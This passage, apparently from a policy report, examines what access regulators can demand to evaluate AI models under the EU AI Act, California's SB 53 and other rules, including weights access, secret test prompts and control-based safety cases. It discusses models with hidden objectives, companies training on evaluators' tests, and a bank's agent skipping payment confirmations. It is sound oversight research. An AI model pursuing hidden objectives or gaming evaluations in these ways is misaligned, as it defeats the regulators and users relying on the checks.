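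Some terms let the evaluators disclose what OpenAI withheld. Transluce will publish a list of the access it requested and the access OpenAI refused. Apollo Research can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can say when OpenAI declines to confirm something. Both can also say when redactions affected their conclusions.

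A reader of the public report may then know that something important is missing, but not what. Transluce's complete findings will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. A regulator deciding whether a system complies would need to see them too.

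## What regulators can demand and what they would need

The evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI see only what those companies have agreed to show them. A regulator can demand to see more if a law gives it the power. Regulators in the European Union now have extensive powers to do this, while American regulators have very few.

### General-purpose models in the EU

The EU's AI Act treats general-purpose models, such as GPT-6 Astra, separately from the systems that companies build with them, such as the bank's agent. The European Commission supervises the models through its AI Office.

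The AI Office can start by requesting documents. Under the wording reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 91 Power to Request Documentation and Information*, the Commission can request the documentation that the Act requires a model's provider (the company that develops it) to draw up, and any other information it needs to assess compliance. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, providers face fines if they don't respond or if their answers are incomplete or misleading.

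Under *Article 92*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, the AI Office can also evaluate the model itself. It can do so to check compliance, if the information it gathered under Article 91 is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, which is roughly a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The article singles out warnings from the Act's panel of independent scientists as a reason to investigate but doesn't require one. The Commission can then request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". (APIs are interfaces that let one program query another.)

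That wording left it unclear whether the Commission could demand a model's weights. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) settles this by providing that access may cover the weights, the source code, the computers that host the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. Access can include everything the provider's own employees can reach. Changing the state of a running system seems to cover steering and activation patching. The regulation doesn't mention fine-tuning, but an examiner who has the weights can fine-tune the model.

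The regulation also lets the Commission specify a minimum speed for access, since a provider could otherwise comply with an order by offering an interface so slow that downloading the activations takes months. The Commission can also make the provider switch off any logs of what the examiners do, if the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require this. This prevents the provider from using the logs to study the tests and train its next model to pass them. But if a spy took over an examiner's account, those logs might be the only record of what the spy did, so the Commission would need to keep its own.

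These powers are new. Article 91 has applied since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 91*, and the implementing regulation took effect on 10 August.

### High-risk systems and their source code

National authorities supervise most of the systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as software that assesses people's creditworthiness. *Article 74*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, gives these authorities full access to a system's documentation and its training, validation and testing data.

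Source code is harder to get. The authority must show that it needs the code to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and that tests and checks based on the provider's data and documents "have been exhausted or proved insufficient".

The word "or" helps the regulator. Suppose a lender has to send every rejected application to a member of staff for review. If the regulator can explain why no feasible number of test applications would reveal a rare way around this review, it shouldn't have to run every possible test before asking for the code.

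Even so, requiring authorities to test a system before they can read its code is inefficient, because they can't use the code to choose the tests. They have to hope that the documents mention any unusual route, such as the separate one for the bank's scheduled payments.

For general-purpose models, Article 92 lets the AI Office ask for source code without having tried any tests. The Office must first have found the provider's information insufficient if it is checking compliance, but not if it is investigating a systemic risk.

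Article 74 doesn't mention weights, but some private assessors have a clearer right to them. An annex to the Act lets notified bodies, the organisations that certify certain products before sale, examine a trained model and its parameters once all other reasonable means have failed. Amendments that the Council of the EU (2026) published in July apply this provision to AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws.

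The EU's general law on product safety also lets national authorities obtain products under a cover identity and reverse-engineer them, and Article 74 of the Act allows them to do this remotely for AI systems. An inspector would therefore have a legal basis for opening an account under an assumed name to test an AI system unannounced, at least where the Act applies.

The authorities will have to wait to enforce most of the high-risk rules. The July amendments delay the duties by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for the uses listed in the Act, and by 12 months, to 2 August 2028, for AI in regulated products, according to the online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

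### Who supervises the bank's agent?

Suppose the bank's agent serves customers in the EU. Article 74 of the AI Act makes the financial supervisor responsible for high-risk systems that banks use to provide financial services. But the payment agent may not be high-risk, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing creditworthiness but not making payments. If it isn't, the supervisor would rely on ordinary banking law, which already allows it to demand records and inspect premises.

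Banking law has no equivalent of the AI Act's special conditions for source code, so the banking supervisor could ask for the code of the payment check on the first day. This could make its job easier.

If an AI developer sells an agent built on its own model, the AI Office is usually the only supervisor under the July amendments. This does not apply to systems that financial institutions provide for their own services. The change took effect on 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*.

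The AI Office's powers over these systems include entering business premises, copying records, and asking staff for explanations and recording the answers, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75a*. It can also order a company to explain its system and to keep data that might otherwise be lost. These powers are much stronger than those in OpenAI's arrangement with Apollo Research, in which OpenAI selects the staff. But the right of entry covers only premises in the EU, and the people who trained the model may work in California.

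In the earlier example, three companies each knew part of why the bank's agent broke the rule. The power to investigate is also split between regulators. The financial supervisor can examine the bank, but only the AI Office can demand the model's weights from its developer.

A national authority that suspects a system of breaking the rules can ask the AI Office to look into it, if the Office supervises that system. The Council of the EU's text gives the Office up to four months to say whether it will act. A model that changes every week would change about 17 times in four months.

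### What the code of practice promises evaluators

Companies can sign the Act's code of practice for general-purpose models to help show that they comply. The code covers both a company's own evaluators and outside evaluators the company brings in.

Apollo Research reports that Appendix 3.4 of the code requires "adequate access" for a company's own evaluators, including access to chains of thought and, as appropriate, activations, gradients and the raw scores behind output probabilities. Under Appendix 3.5, outside evaluators should get "appropriate" access, which according to Charnock and colleagues can mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or "other more innovative processes".

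The code doesn't specify what any of these terms means in practice. Charnock and colleagues' levels AL1 to AL3 are one proposed reading, but a company can read the code differently. If "best practice" means what leading companies usually do, those companies set their own standard, and a week of access could meet it if none of them offers more.

Apollo Research suggests a rule that would be easier to check. If a company's own evaluators used some kind of access, outside evaluators should get the equivalent, unless the company can show that the outsiders don't need it or that an alternative works as well. The rule is a good one, though Apollo Research would benefit from it. A regulator could enforce it by comparing the company's test reports with a list of what outsiders received. However, the rule could discourage internal testing, because a company that never examines activations would owe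 outsiders no access to them.

Charnock and colleagues also mention AEF-1, a standard for external evaluations that requires enough access to assess the characteristic being evaluated. This requirement is closer to what a regulator needs, because testing refusals and searching for a hidden objective require very different access.

### The United States, and a British comparison

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on disclosure. Large developers of leading models have to publish a safety framework, publish a transparency report for each new model, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The transparency report has to describe how far outside evaluators were involved, but the law doesn't require outside evaluation or give any state office the right to test a model.

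Under SB 53, California's Attorney General can seek civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including when a company breaks its own framework. Seth and Sankarapu mistakenly describe the law as having no civil penalties. If a company's framework promises to test every model for 20 days before release, dated test records could show that it tested one for only five. The Attorney General would first need a reason to ask for the records.

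New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows a similar approach but allows only 72 hours to report an incident. In California, SB 813, introduced in 2025, proposed that the Attorney General approve private bodies to certify AI models, and AB 1405, introduced the same year, proposed a state register of AI auditors. Neither bill would by itself give an auditor access to a model if its developer refused. The accord AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026 is voluntary, so regulators cannot use it to compel access either.

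The US government can also ask for access as a customer. Apollo Research suggests that the government require standard evaluations when it buys AI for high-stakes uses. A developer that refused would lose the contract, which may be a stronger incentive than a $1 million fine.

Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, has a power that AI regulators could copy. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, it can require an online platform to let it watch remotely, in real time, how the platform's algorithms work. It can also require the platform to run a test that Ofcom specifies and hand over the results. A financial supervisor with the same power could watch the bank's agent handle live requests and have the bank insert test payments, without needing a copy of the model.

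Reed and colleagues, whose research Microsoft funded, argue that supervision after the event is ineffective for managing the risks of autonomous AI, and they want regulation to become active instead of reactive. Real-time monitoring also addresses this concern, because an inspector who sees an agent starting to skip confirmations can have it stopped the same day.

### The audit gap

Seth and Sankarapu argue that laws presume more checking than anyone can do. They call the distance between the access a law presumes and the access independent verifiers have the audit gap. For a law $i$, it is the interval

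$$[V_i, A_i]$$

where $A_i$ is the level of access that the law's accepted evidence implicitly assumes, and $V_i$ is the highest level that verifiers could routinely get under voluntary agreements in 2024 and 2025. The levels run from behavioural through outside-the-box, grey-box and white-box to "state-embedded", where state officials do the checking. If $V_i$ is at least as high as $A_i$, there is no gap.

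They coded 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks and found none whose claims verifiers could fully check. Singapore's AI Verify came closest, because tests can measure the properties it covers, such as limits on bias.

Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that their coding is partly a matter of judgement. They checked only four of the 21 entries against the original legal texts. They assign California's SB 53 and the EU's rules on systemic risk the same kinds of access, behavioural and outside-the-box. But they rate the gap for SB 53 as more severe because, in their view, its reports would be meaningful only if developers could establish things such as the absence of hidden objectives.

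But SB 53 can also be read as requiring a company only to describe how it assessed the risk, which a regulator could check from documents. On that reading, the gap between what regulators can demand and what they would need is much smaller, but the law also guarantees less.

Another problem with the scale is that it places outside-the-box access between behavioural and grey-box access, while Casper and colleagues treat it as a separate kind of access.

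Still, some legal requirements clearly go beyond what the available evidence can establish. The AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to "correctly interpret" its output, but sets no standard for correctness. A lender could give its staff a chart highlighting the words in an application that supposedly mattered most to the system's decision. Seth and Sankarapu point out that such charts could satisfy a permissive reading of the law without giving good reason to believe the explanation.

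Their estimate of $V_i$ also predates the Commission's regulation of July 2026. EU law now permits white-box access and more for general-purpose models, so the legal part of the gap has largely closed. But even if the Commission obtained all of a model's weights, it would still have no method to show that the model has no hidden objective.

### Matching the claim to the access

A regulator can avoid asking for too much or too little by starting from the compliance claim it wants to check. The table uses EU powers because they are the most extensive.

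| Claim | Suitable evidence | Minimum access | Legal power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rates for equally qualified men and women differ by at most 2 percentage points | Records of real loan decisions | Outside-the-box: decisions and applicants' details | Banking supervision; Article 74 for documents and development data |
| The model refuses at least 99% of a stated range of requests for help with biological weapons | The regulator's own prompts, with filters on and off | Black-box, with control over the filters | Article 92 |
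| The model can't take over a well-defended company network | Tests with good tools and enough time, on a fine-tuned copy and a version without refusals | De facto white-box | Article 92 and the regulation of July 2026 |
| The agent can't make a payment without the customer's confirmation | Code of the payment check, planted violations, and logs compared with payment records | Outside-the-box: code, settings and logs | Banking supervision |
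| The model has no hidden objective | Nothing sufficient; probes with known error rates, training data and monitoring can make one less likely | White-box, plus training data | Article 92 can provide the access |

Checking the bias limit requires a lot of data but no access to the model. If the lender approves about 60% of applicants, the supervisor needs roughly 4,600 comparable cases from each group to measure the difference in approval rates to within 2 percentage points. Article 74 may not provide these cases, because the data it names are those the provider used to develop the system. The supervisor needs decisions about real applicants, which it can get from the lender. But if the limit concerned ethnicity and the lender didn't record it, even complete access to the lender's files wouldn't show whether the system complied.

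Before testing the refusal rate, the regulator has to agree with the company on the range of requests. Otherwise the company can answer a bad result by saying the prompts were unrepresentative. If the claim concerns only the finished product, the regulator doesn't strictly need to test with the filters off, but doing so shows how much the result depends on them.

An examiner needs much deeper access to a model to verify a capability ceiling than to verify a refusal rate. Seth and Sankarapu say behavioural tests are sufficient to show that a model has a capability. But a ceiling is a claim that the model lacks a capability, and a low score is weak evidence of that until the examiner has tried fine-tuning the model.

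The claim about the agent's permissions is the easiest to verify, provided the bank put the payment check in ordinary software. If the only safeguard is an instruction telling the agent to ask first, the bank can't justify saying that the agent is unable to pay without asking. It should instead claim a maximum violation rate, which the supervisor would need hundreds of thousands of realistic tests to verify.

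### Cost, skill and security

Full inspections take a lot of staff. Suppose a supervisor is responsible for 1,000 AI agents, and a full inspection of one takes an inspector 20 working days. Inspecting them all every year would take about 90 full-time inspectors. Checking only their payment controls, at two days per agent, would take about nine. The supervisor could do the short check on every agent and save full inspections for agents whose records look wrong.

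The AI Office can reclaim all its costs from a company in cases of non-compliance, but taxpayers fund inspections that find no violations. Providing access also burdens companies. Charnock and colleagues warn that developers may lack staff experienced in giving outsiders secure access. They suggest appointing one person to coordinate each evaluation and using standard terms, so that the two sides spend less time negotiating.

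Regulators also lack people who can do this work. The European Commission can appoint outside experts, but it has to consider whether they share owners, managers, staff or resources with any AI provider, and any contracts they had with one over at least the previous 12 months. Such ties don't automatically disqualify an expert. METR, Apollo Research and Transluce all have agreements with leading developers, and few other organisations have examined unreleased models from the inside, so the Commission may often have to choose between experienced experts and independent ones.

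A regulator needs less skill to question evidence than to produce it. An official who has never trained a probe can still ask how often the probe flags honest models and whether the company ran the test more than once. Such questions won't uncover sophisticated deception, but they would have exposed the weakness in Anthropic's survey of 16 employees.

The strongest argument against deep access is security. A regulator that held copies of several leading models' weights would be an attractive target for spies. But the EU's regulation doesn't require the Commission to take copies, so its examiners could work with the weights on the developer's servers. Experts must also keep the information confidential and maintain security protocols.

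The regulator may also need to keep its own test prompts secret. Suppose the Commission uses a set of secret prompts to find a violation. Before it can fine the company, it has to give the company the documents mentioned in its preliminary findings, and the company could then train future models on those prompts. As a partial solution, the regulation lets the Commission redact confidential information in the company's copy and show the full version to named outside lawyers and technical experts, who must not pass it on. They can then check the test on the company's behalf without its engineers seeing the prompts.

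### When no evidence is sufficient

Seth and Sankarapu want laws to state what behavioural tests can establish, and to set one standard for showing measurable properties and another for showing the absence of hidden ones. If nobody can support a claim, they want governments to ask for a narrower one, such as that specified methods found no hidden objective.

If a regulator accepts a narrower claim, the law no longer overstates the evidence, but the model is no safer. A company could still run every specified test, report the results truthfully and release a model with a hidden objective. The regulator should therefore consider limiting what the system can do.

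For example, the supervisor might allow the bank's agent to make payments only to people the customer has paid before, up to €200 each and €1 million a day in total. If the bank's payment system enforces these limits, the agent can't move more than €1 million in a day, whatever its objectives. The supervisor can then check the payment system, which is ordinary software, instead of trying to establish the model's objectives, which nobody can do.

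Seth and Sankarapu discuss a similar approach by Korbak and colleagues, who sketched a safety case based on controls that limit the risk even if the model is misaligned. Seth and Sankarapu reply that this works only as long as the controls hold, and that laws often require answers about the model itself. Both points are correct, but the second is a reason to change what the law requires wherever controls would protect people better than those answers would.

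Limits on a model's permissions, such as its access to a payment system, don't help if a single answer could cause the harm, as instructions for making a biological weapon could. The remaining options are to offer the model only to vetted users, remove the capability, or not release the model.

The Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, but only if the matter is urgent because of a risk of serious damage and there is a prima facie case that the provider has broken the Act. The Commission would struggle to meet that test by arguing only that nobody knows whether the model has a hidden objective.

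Much therefore depends on who has the burden of proof. When tests are inadequate, a company cannot release its model if the law requires it to show first that the model stays below a capability ceiling, but it can if the regulator has to show that the model exceeds the ceiling. Lawmakers could put the burden on the company for the few capabilities that could cause a catastrophe, and leave it with the regulator for rules such as the bank's, where customers can get their money back.
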